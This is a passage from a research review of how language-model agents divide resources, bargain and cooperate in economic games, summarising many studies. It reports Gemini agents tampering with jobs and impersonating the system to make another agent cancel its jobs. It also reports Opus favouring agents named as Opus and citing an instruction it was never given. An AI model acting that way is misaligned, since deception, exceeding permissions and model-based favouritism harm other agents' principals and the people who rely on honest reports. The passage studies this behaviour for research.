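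Three of the seven settings resemble dictator games. One agent holds all of a resource, which is just enough for its own work. The other has none and can ask for some, but cannot offer anything in return.

In the first setting, two agents share a computing cluster. One agent has six jobs of about 18 minutes each, which fill all the available time. The other has six jobs of about 3 minutes each and will finish none of them unless the first agent gives up a slot. In the second setting, one agent holds 48,000 units of software-testing capacity, exactly enough for its own six batches, while 12,000 units would clear the other agent's backlog. In the third, two purchasing desks work in the same department. One has $12,382 and a list of six items that costs $12,245, and the other has no money and a list of eight items that costs $1,987.

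Each of five models played both roles with every model, usually for 20 sessions per pairing. The table shows the average share of its jobs that a model gave up in the cluster setting. For the other two settings, it shows how often the model gave capacity, or enough money to buy the other desk's whole list.

| Model holding the resource | Cluster jobs given up | Gave test capacity | Gave purchasing money |
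|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7% | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 95% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4% | 86% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9% | 88% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.5% | 98% | 3.6% |

No model was consistently generous. GPT-5.5 gave in 95% of sessions in one setting and 3% in another, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the least willing to share test capacity but the most willing to share money. Different instructions probably explain part of this variation, but the settings differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled test of the instructions. Agents in the test-capacity setting were told only to do what the situation called for, while agents in the purchasing setting were told to complete their assigned task. When one Opus agent made repeated requests, GPT-5.5 replied every turn that a transfer would prevent it from completing its list.

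Both desks buy for the same department. If the first desk transferred $1,987, it would have to give up one item, but the other desk could buy all eight of its items. The department would then get 13 of its 14 items instead of 6. In this case, an agent that keeps the money follows its instructions and takes nothing from the other desk, but it may harm the organisation that assigned the task.

Opus sometimes cited an obligation that was not in its instructions. In one session with test capacity, it justified keeping everything by referring to a mandate to clear its own backlog. Opus also ran with a high reasoning setting, which the software the researchers used did not offer for the other models. Cassel and colleagues note that this may explain some of its low giving.

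The most striking result is that Opus tended to help other Opus agents more than other models. It gave test capacity to another Opus agent in 75% of sessions and to the other four models in 26%. In the purchasing setting, the figures were 45% and 21%. On the cluster, it gave up 22.5% of its jobs for another Opus agent and 17.7% for the others, a difference too small to be reliable.

Other Opus agents might have asked more persuasively. To test this, Cassel and colleagues varied the recipient's real identity and its displayed name independently in the purchasing setting. The first agent was always Opus. The recipient was either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the first agent saw either name. Cassel and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 80 times.

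| Recipient's actual model | Name shown | Opus gave money |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 26.3% |

Opus gave money in 55% of sessions when it saw its own name and in 21% when it saw GPT-5.5's. The recipient's actual model made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the name caused the favouritism, at least in this setting.

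Opus rarely mentioned the name in its visible text. Cassel and colleagues repeated the test-capacity setting with two Opus agents and obtained summaries of the first agent's reasoning. In 14 of 40 sessions, Opus stated that the other agent's identity had influenced its decision, and it gave capacity in all 14. Some summaries described the other agent as effectively the same agent. In those sessions, Opus may have treated sharing as moving resources between its own tasks.

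The other models did not share this bias when dividing resources. Across all five models, giving test capacity averaged 83.0% between agents running the same model and 80.0% between agents running different models. For purchasing money, the averages were 13.5% and 11.5%. Gemini did treat its own family better on average over the seven settings, but mainly by offering comfort or help to struggling agents. Grok gave less to other Grok agents, but this is harder to interpret because Grok often failed to ask for resources. On the cluster, it asked in only 23% of sessions, while every other model asked in at least 86%.

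Favouritism of this kind could harm people who never see it. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT agents than to those represented by Claude agents. The customers with GPT agents would lose money because of which company's model they chose.

What a model gives up by helping also matters, though Cassel and colleagues varied this systematically in a setting without shared resources. Opus monitored conversations between agents and could intervene when one used hostile language towards another. Its instructions included the number of other conversations that would go unreviewed if it did. Opus always intervened when the number was below three and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. This result covers only the three conversations, out of six, in which the number affected its decision. In another test, Opus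 stayed with its own task when a colleague expressed moderate distress, but nearly always left it to help when the distress was high.

Across all seven settings, Opus acted with apparent regard for the other agent 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for the other models. Much of its lead came from comforting other agents and adding safeguards when it designed experiments on them. GPT-5.5 offered little comfort but relatively more practical help, so a model's kind words are a poor guide to how much it will share.

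Some recipients tried to get around their lack of power. On the cluster, Gemini attempted to tamper with its own jobs or interfere with the other agent in 61% of its sessions as recipient, while no other model did so in more than 11%. In ten messages, Gemini agents impersonated the system and told the other agent to cancel its jobs. The cluster's permissions blocked every attempt to alter another agent's jobs directly, and the agents that received the false messages generally recognised them as false. Cassel and colleagues excluded 46 of the 500 cluster sessions because the results failed their checks. Gemini held the resource in 18 of those, so its low rate of sharing on the cluster is less certain.

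### What moves the split inside a model

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal activity that determines how much a model gives. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model whose internal activity researchers can inspect and alter.

Zhang and colleagues began with two prompts that differed in a single word, telling the model that it was either a generous or a selfish decision maker. They took the ten most likely next pieces of text, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged them, weighted by probability, rather than collecting written answers. The model gave 49.1% under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. With no personality assigned, it gave 46.4%, close to the generous result.

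The next step was to find what differed inside the model between the two prompts. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers that rarely have a clear meaning individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few active "features" drawn from a much larger set. These features are often easier to interpret because many respond to a recognisable idea.

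For each of the model's 32 layers, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activity under the selfish prompt from the activity under the generous one. If **h** is the activity in a layer and **d** is the direction associated with one feature, that feature's score is

score = (**h**(generous) − **h**(selfish)) · **d**

A large positive score means the generous prompt moves the model's activity strongly in that feature's direction, and a large negative score means the selfish prompt does. To avoid features that reflected only one wording, the researchers repeated the calculation with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the sum, the phrasing or the adjectives. They kept only features that scored strongly in the same direction in every pair. The 2,048 highest-ranking features made up 0.024% of the total and were most common in the middle layers.

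Zhang and colleagues then sorted these features by the kinds of task in which they were active. They used "System 1" for the features most associated with quick judgements, such as recognising the sentiment of a sentence, and "System 2" for those most associated with reasoning in several steps, such as solving school mathematics problems. The names come from the psychology of fast and slow thinking, but the researchers use them only as labels for patterns of activity and do not claim that the model thinks in two ways as people do.

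To find out whether the features affect the split, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model with the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the System 2 features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the System 1 features lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing an equally large random set of unclassified features lowered it by 0.6 points. The reverse replacement, under the selfish prompt, raised giving in a similar pattern.

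The System 2 features therefore help to cause the split, but their effect is only about two-fifths of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. The result does not show that the model deliberates about fairness. The tasks used to identify System 2 features included arithmetic, so some of these features may only help the model calculate half of the sum.

Zhang and colleagues also built an intervention that needs no generous or selfish prompt. They combined the differences in the System 1 and System 2 features into a steering vector **f**, which they added to the model's activity as it responded to a neutral prompt:

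new activity = **h** + α**f**

The number α sets the direction and strength of the push. Positive values moved the dictator's choice towards an equal split, and negative values towards giving nothing.

The same vector also changed behaviour in other games. As the investor in a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% when α was 1 and 2.8% when α was −1. Positive steering also raised contributions in a public goods game and offers in an ultimatum game. It had almost no effect on three numerical puzzles, which suggests it does not simply make the model prefer larger numbers.

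In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised the lowest offer that the model would accept as a responder. A purely generous responder would have no reason to demand more, so this result suggests that the vector strengthens a preference for equal shares and that "altruism" is not quite the right name for what it controls. Such a preference would benefit the recipient when the model divides the money, and the model when someone else does.

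Llama's unsteered result in the trust game is another reason not to treat generosity in the dictator game as a general trait. Llama gave nearly half its money to a recipient who could return nothing, but sent only about a sixth to a trustee who could have repaid it. An investor concerned with the other player's welfare would have more reason to send money in the trust game, because the experimenter triples it.

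All of these interventions used one model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models, or models with different post-training, may use other features to divide money. Zhang and colleagues also did not trace how the features they found interact with the rest of the network. The steering experiments show that a developer can make this model more or less exploitative without changing its instructions, but not why GPT-4o chooses half or why GPT-4o-mini empties a common pool.

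## Offers, rejections and haggling

In the ultimatum game, even a selfish proposer may offer a lot to avoid rejection. A proposer who offers x of 100 tokens expects to earn (100 − x) × p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the responder accepts. If the responder accepts 20 tokens half the time and 40 every time, offering 20 earns 40 on average and offering 40 earns 60, so a selfish proposer would offer 40 rather than 20.

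Comparing a player's choices in the dictator and ultimatum games separates generosity from fear of rejection. If a player gives 28 tokens as dictator and offers 40 in the ultimatum game, only the extra 12 can be a response to the responder's power to reject the offer. A player who gives the same amount in both games may be generous, or may have overlooked that power.

### Ten models in both games

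Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran this comparison on ten models. They used the design of a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in northeast India, where 916 people played for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a sum of 200,000 rupees and collected 150 answers from each model in every condition.

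| Model | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more than it gave as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest sum |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of a model that makes offers to avoid rejection rather than to be generous. It almost always gave nothing as dictator, when the other player could not refuse. As proposer, when the other player could reject the offer, it most often offered a single rupee but also made many larger offers. In one published example with 20 rupees at stake, its reasoning starts with an offer of 1 rupee, mentions that people reject low offers in experiments, and then compares offers of 4 and 5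 rupees.

Five models gave more as dictators than as proposers, and Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish the two games. The prompts might instead explain the difference. Both state that giving the minimum will earn the model the most, but the ultimatum prompt adds the argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. A model that relied on this argument would have no reason to expect rejection, and might offer less than it gave as dictator.

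Andersen and colleagues wrote the instructions this way to draw out low offers. Their human proposers offered only 19% on average, about half the usual figure, so a model that offers more than this is not necessarily more generous than people normally are. GPT-5.1's 45% is still striking, because it came right after an explanation in the prompt of why a proposer should offer as little as possible.

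People in the Indian experiment offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model to do so consistently. Nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt stated that they already owned 493 rupees, though the effect was very small for three of them. Prior wealth had made no significant difference to people's offers. The standard prompt opened with an instruction to respond as a human would. Repeating this instruction at the end of the prompt raised offers in seven models.

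### Paying too much to avoid rejection

Some models offer well over half. Fear of rejection can justify an offer of half, but hardly more, because even a responder who insists on equality will accept an equal split. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, tested six models, most of them small, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share the model would accept as responder.

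| Model | Average offer | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |

On average, every model offered more than the smallest amount it would have accepted itself. The models' written explanations mostly treat rejection as the main danger. Mistral, advising a person who had $10 to divide with an AI, recommended giving away $9 to make acceptance more likely, which would leave the person only $1. Many explanations mention fairness, but usually as a way to get the offer accepted. Some appeal to tit-for-tat, which makes no sense in a game played once. Araujo and Uhlig caution that such explanations do not reliably show what produced an offer.

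The averages hide large differences between situations. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, and about 72 percentage points less when it advised a person. Three other models also offered less when advising. DeepSeek offered 27 points more to a human responder than to an AI, while Gemma offered 24 points less. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered four models' offers by 5 to 13 points, left GPT-5 mini's unchanged and raised Gemma's.

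Araujo and Uhlig then estimated how much money the proposers lost. If the sum is U and the responder would accept m, a proposer can earn at most U − m. If the proposer actually earns π, then

share forgone = (U − m − π) / (U − m)

They set m, the smallest offer the responder accepts, at 25% of the sum for human responders. For AI responders, they used the average share that the same model had said it would accept. With 100 tokens and a human responder, a proposer can earn at most 75. A proposer who offers 50 earns 50, a third less than the maximum, and one who offers 10 earns nothing, because the responder rejects the offer.

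The measure therefore counts both offering too much and offering too little as mistakes. Playing for itself against another AI, Llama 3.3 gave up 96% of the maximum by giving nearly everything away. When DeepSeek advised a person facing an AI, it lost 100% because it recommended offering about 10%, less than DeepSeek itself would have accepted as the responder. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training for politeness causes these losses, but they did not test this, and it cannot easily explain DeepSeek's low offer.

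The 25% figure for human responders may also be too low. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people raised the minimum they would accept when a language model made the offer. If this holds generally, an agent bargaining with people has to offer more than a person would have to.

### Responders that accept almost anything

GPT-5 mini's lowest acceptable share corresponds to $23 out of $10,000. Accepting so little is the selfish solution in a game played once, but it is a bad policy for a model that many people use. Proposers who know a model's threshold will offer 40 tokens out of 100 if it rejects anything less, but only 1 if it accepts 1. Refusing low offers helps only if proposers know about it beforehand, and a company that deals with thousands of agents running on one model needs to discover that model's threshold only once.

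Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, tested whether a different personality makes responders harder to exploit. The proposer could either split €40 equally or keep €32 and leave €8. Each of the 17 open models played without an assigned personality and with each of five, which ranged from fair and cooperative to ruthless.

As proposers, the models chose the equal split 91% of the time with the fairest personality and 17% with the most ruthless. They changed much less as responders, accepting the €8 in 69% of cases with the fairest personality, 92% with the middle one and 75% with the most ruthless. A few sentences in a prompt were therefore enough to make most of these models greedy, but they still usually accepted a bad deal.

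On average, the models accepted the €8 offer about as often as people did (80% against 81%), but individual models varied widely. Five accepted every time, whatever their personality, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted only 20% of the time. Ferraz and colleagues warn that responders who don't punish unfair offers may enable exploitation. Their comparison with selfish people is hard to use because they write in one place that selfish people reject unfair offers more often, and in another that selfish people accept them more readily.

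### Counteroffers and the value of patience

Most real negotiations allow a counteroffer, which gives the responder a better alternative than ending up with nothing. In the standard model, two players take turns making offers to divide a sum. If one rejects an offer, both must wait until the next round to receive anything. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much of its value a payoff keeps when it is delayed by one round. To a player with a discount factor of 0.9, a token in the next round is worth 0.9 tokens now.

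Ariel Rubinstein solved this game in 1982 for selfish players who know each other's discount factors and can go on making offers indefinitely. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when player 1 makes the offer, and y the share that player 2 keeps when player 2 makes it. Each player offers the other exactly what waiting a round would be worth to them:

1 − x = d2·y

1 − y = d1·x

Solving the two equations gives the first player's share:

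x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1's share is x = 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%, and player 2 gets 47%. Player 2 accepts at once because rejecting would bring at most 53% a round later, which is worth only 0.9 × 53%, or 47%, today.

Patience matters more than moving first. If player 2's discount factor drops to 0.8, player 1's share rises to 71%. If player 1's discount factor drops to 0.8 instead, player 1's share falls to 36%. A player 2 who places no value on the next round gets nothing, which is the selfish solution of the ultimatum game. As *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out, the advantage of moving first disappears when both players are very patient, and the split approaches half each.

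Human haggling supports part of this. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid lower prices and experienced players got more of the gain. But buyers and sellers did not agree immediately. Sellers lowered their offers and buyers raised theirs until they met.

### Haggling between models

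Language models also negotiate for more rounds than theory predicts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. Because of this private information, even ideal players sometimes need more than one round. The models averaged 2.98 rounds, compared with a theoretical average of 1.25.

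The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, and before counting delay the contracts achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit. Delay reduced that profit by 21% to 34%, depending on the discount factors. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, not as an estimate of the real losses from waiting, and software agents can exchange three offers very quickly.

The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. The losing side's agent would have served its client better by walking away. A simple automatic check on profit would catch these contracts.

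Stronger models generally got a larger share than weaker models from the same company. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, for example, a GPT-5.2 buyer captured 37.9% of the gain and a GPT-5-mini buyer 35.2%. Across companies, a model's provider mattered more than its strength. When both models came from the same provider, buyers captured an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. As a seller, Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% against strong models from the other two companies, a weakness that testing it only as a buyer would miss.

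The patience written into the prompts had the largest influence on the split, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment deliberately produced. Both agents could see both discount factors. Rubinstein's model treats patience as a characteristic of the player, but Liang and Xu point out that a firm can set its agent's stated patience separately from what delay really costs the firm.

### First offers and consistent winners

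In Rubinstein's bargaining model, players calculate their first offer from the other side's alternatives. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Rationality* that language models often start from a round number instead. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three games with several turns of conversation. In one, a seller and a buyer haggled over an item, and neither knew what it was worth to the other.

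In 100 such games between copies of the same model, the seller's cost varied between 20 and 40 and the buyer's valuation between 60 and 80. Opening prices clustered at multiples of five, especially 50, whatever the item had cost. Ríos and colleagues also compared the opening price with the final one, after placing both on a scale from 0, the seller's cost, to 1, the buyer's valuation:

scaled price = (price − seller's cost) / (buyer's valuation − seller's cost)

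The rank correlation between the two was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 means the games were in the same order on both. Ríos and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned.

The correlation probably overstates the effect, because both prices are scaled by the same two private values. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 45. The opening price would then explain no differences between deals, but the two scaled prices would still tend to rise and fall together as the private values changed. Many sellers did open at 50, so the scaling may account for part of the correlation.

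Changing only the opening is a better test. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models agreed on a lower average price when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did. In the same experiments, small models such as GPT-4o mini sometimes took back concessions, which people rarely do.

In a second set of buyer-seller games, the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, so a deal created a gain of 20. Each model played 120 games in each role, 20 against each of the six models, including itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents both as buyer and as seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller but badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, although it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks.

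The widest gap came in a multi-turn ultimatum game, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, as proposer, kept an average of 83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini. Ríos and colleagues describe such results as exploitation of weaker models, but being the proposer was itself an advantage, so the result reflects both the role and the model.

In the third game, two players traded items, and each tried to end up with as many as possible. A player's payoff was the number of items received minus the number given away, so one player's gain was the other's loss. A player with that goal should never accept a losing trade. When Gemini made the first offer, it consistently came out ahead, which means its opponents kept accepting trades in which they gave away more items than they received.

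### Knowing the opponent

If models have stable habits, an agent that recognises those habits should be able to exploit them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, using GLEE, an online platform where language agents compete in economic games. Their five agents, which combined fixed rules with decisions by Claude Sonnet 5, played 298,357 games against a wide range of opponents between 3 and 17 August 2026. About a third of the games involved dividing a sum, a third buying or selling an item, and a third persuading a buyer or deciding whether to trust a seller.

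The researchers used fixed rules to assign opponents any of seven labels, such as collaborative, hardline or manipulative. In the buying and selling games, 44.6% of opponents were labelled hardline and 27.8% collaborative. Hardline was also the most common label when the players divided a sum, at 11.0%. Manipulative opponents were rare, at 5.7% in buying and selling and 0.4% in dividing. These percentages depend on the researchers' own rules, and no independent human coders checked the labels.

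Zhang, Yang and colleagues then tested their agents with and without a detailed summary of the current opponent's behaviour, against the most common type of opponent in each game. In simulations, the summary changed the agents' choice of strategy in 10.5% of cases when they were dividing a sum and 12.8% when they were buying or selling. It changed their average score by less than a quarter of a point out of 100.

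In live games, the score was the agent's percentile among results in the same role and situation. When dividing a sum, the average was 2.5 points higher with the summary, but only 38 games qualified for the comparison and the 95% interval ran from −13.1 to 18.6. When buying or selling, it was 1.9 points higher, with 100 qualifying games and an interval from −8.4 to 12.2. The persuasion games first gave a small negative estimate. After a redesign that let the summary change the agent's actual messages and purchases, the estimate was 7.3 points, but its interval also included zero.

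The study therefore doesn't establish that knowing an opponent's habits helps an agent exploit them, but its intervals don't rule out large gains. The version without the summary could also adapt to the opponent to some extent, since it saw the state of the game and, in the redesigned persuasion test, the conversation.

### A market with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested negotiating agents with real owners and goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person received a budget of $100 and an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted offers and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone.

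Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, represented everyone in two of the runs. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know which run would count. The one that counted had only Opus agents, which made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then exchanged the actual items.

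In the mixed runs, people with Opus agents made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. Using the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

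People mostly failed to notice the disadvantage of having the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. Nobody lost money through having the weaker agent, because no goods changed hands in the mixed runs. The participants were also volunteers from the company that ran the test and made both models.

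Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Such instructions change only an agent's manner. The stated patience that had a large effect in the supply-contract negotiations was a discount factor that both agents could see, so it changed the terms of the game.

### Exploitation or service to a client

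Hard bargaining for a client is not in itself exploitation, even when it wins nearly all of the gain from the trade. Suppose an item cost the client 40, and the agent sells it for 59 to a buyer who values it at 60. The buyer is still slightly better off than without a deal. If the agent got that price because the client could wait or had other buyers, it was doing its job.

The loss-making supply contracts are different, because they left one party worse off than if its agent had rejected them. The other side profited from an error rather than from a stronger position. An agent that keeps offering such contracts because it has learned that a particular model accepts them is exploiting that model's client. The agreement of the client's agent makes little difference, since the client would have refused.

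Anchoring falls between these cases. Human sellers often open with a high price, and a competent buyer can answer with a low one. The tactic becomes exploitative when the seller knows that the buyer's model can't avoid being swayed by the first number it is given, because the buyer's freedom to bargain is then only nominal. Ríos and colleagues did not show that any model chose its opening price for this reason, and the preference for 50 suggests a less calculated choice.

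People can't be expected to replace a weak agent if they can't tell that it is weak. In Anthropic's market, the people randomly assigned Haiku rated their deals as no less fair than other users did. A buyer who never learns that another agent would have paid $2.45 less has no reason to switch. Competition between agents therefore won't reliably correct the problem unless someone measures the difference and tells the people affected.

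Good service also depends on what the client wants, which may not be the best price. One participant in Anthropic's market said in the interview that the other traders would be coworkers and it was important to come across as nice, not as a haggler. An agent that got an extra $27 from a colleague for a broken bike would have served this participant badly.

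## Repeated play: who defects, and when

The last round of a repeated game is the safest time to exploit a cooperative partner, so researchers need to know when a model defects and against whom, as well as how often.

### Twenty-five models in ten games

Affonso made the widest comparison, testing 25 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba on 38 games. The models played much alike in the auctions and coordination problems. They differed most in ten games about cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, the common-pool game, the diner's dilemma and the El Farol bar game, in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go.

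The table covers the nine models for which Affonso published round-by-round results. Each figure is the percentage of choices that were cooperative, pooled over the ten games and all opponents.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round nine | Round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
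| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 4.1 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The 48-fold spread from GPT-5 Nano to Claude Opus 4.6 is imprecise because it divides by a number close to zero. GPT-5 Nano's 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 1.9%, and that uncertainty alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 38 to 72. The difference of 70 percentage points is a more stable measure.

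Nine frontier models, including every Claude model in the table, played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, once for each combination of game and program. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played against themselves and one another, five times per combination.

This affects the results because most models respond to what their partner does. From round two onwards, Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after a partner cooperated and 5.1% after a partner defected. If Opus had kept its own response rates but faced Haiku's mix of partner moves, it would have cooperated in about 49% of those rounds instead of 68%, and its lead over Haiku would have shrunk from 32 points to 12. This estimate is rough because a cooperative model also draws more cooperation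 from its partners. But it suggests that much of the gap between Anthropic's cheap and frontier models, which Affonso attributes to capability, may come from differences in how their opponents played.

Comparisons within each group are safer. Among the frontier models, the four from Anthropic cooperated in 69% to 72% of rounds, while the five from OpenAI and Google ranged from 23% (GPT-5.3) to 56%. The 16 cheaper models also differed widely, from 1.5% to 56.8%.

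The paper's trial counts are inconsistent. It states a total of 51,906 trials, but also gives 54,560 for the cheaper models and about 3,300 for the frontier models, which add up to roughly 57,900. Its list of individual models gives 47,969 and 3,937 respectively, which do sum to 51,906, so the higher total probably describes the planned experiment. The number of cooperation trials per cheaper model also varies from 262 to 616, so even these models may not have faced the same mix of opponents.

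### The last round

Affonso identifies three patterns. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56% to 59% of final rounds, whereas people typically do so in 10% to 20%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of its ninth rounds but in none of its 61 tenth rounds. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

The Claude models' final-round cooperation rates understate how often they cooperated with cooperative partners, because the averages include games against programs that always defect. Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round ten as in round nine, so the approaching end had no visible effect. Affonso reports that in the standard prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's frontier models always cooperated with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would have earned them more at no risk. Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate nevertheless fell from 61% to 32%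 in the last round, so it must have defected late in other games or against other programs.

Gemini 3 Pro's drop in cooperation in round ten looks like exploitation. It rarely cooperated after a partner had defected, so most of the partners it was still cooperating with in round nine had cooperated with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 also stopped cooperating almost completely in round ten, so late defection is not limited to Google's models. Affonso's definition of the pattern excludes these two models because it requires more than 50% cooperation in round nine.

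Affonso suggests that the most cooperative Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. However, defecting in the last round does not require backward induction, because a selfish player only needs to notice that no rounds remain.

Instructions may also matter. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, each played once. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected. The sixth model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, but less often in the public goods game. The results show that a model with a high cooperation rate in one study can defect almost every time in another, when it has a selfish goal and no future rounds. They do not cover the Claude models that cooperated most in Affonso's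 final rounds.

### Responding to the partner's last move

Affonso also groups models by how often they cooperate after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects. Tit-for-tat would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. "Strict reciprocators" score above 60% and below 10%, and include the frontier Claude models. "Grudge-holders" score above 60% and below 3%, and include the Gemini 3 models. "Unconditional defectors", such as GPT-5 Nano, score below 20% and below 10%.

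The first two types are hard to tell apart. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after about 9 of 222, a difference too small to justify separate types. GPT-4.1, which cooperated after 1.5% of defections, meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

Affonso compares the grudge-holders to grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects for the rest of the game. The two rates cannot establish that the comparison holds, because tit-for-tat also defects immediately after a partner's defection and differs only in what it does once the partner cooperates again. A habit of defecting in round ten also lowers the first rate, since one in nine of a player's responses comes in that round.

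The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 defected in every round after its partner defected once, even when the partner later cooperated. It also describes 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the oddest profile in Affonso's data. It cooperated more often after its partners defected (22.2% of the time) than after they cooperated (14.3%), so a partner that noticed this could exploit it by always defecting.

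### Changes between versions and developers

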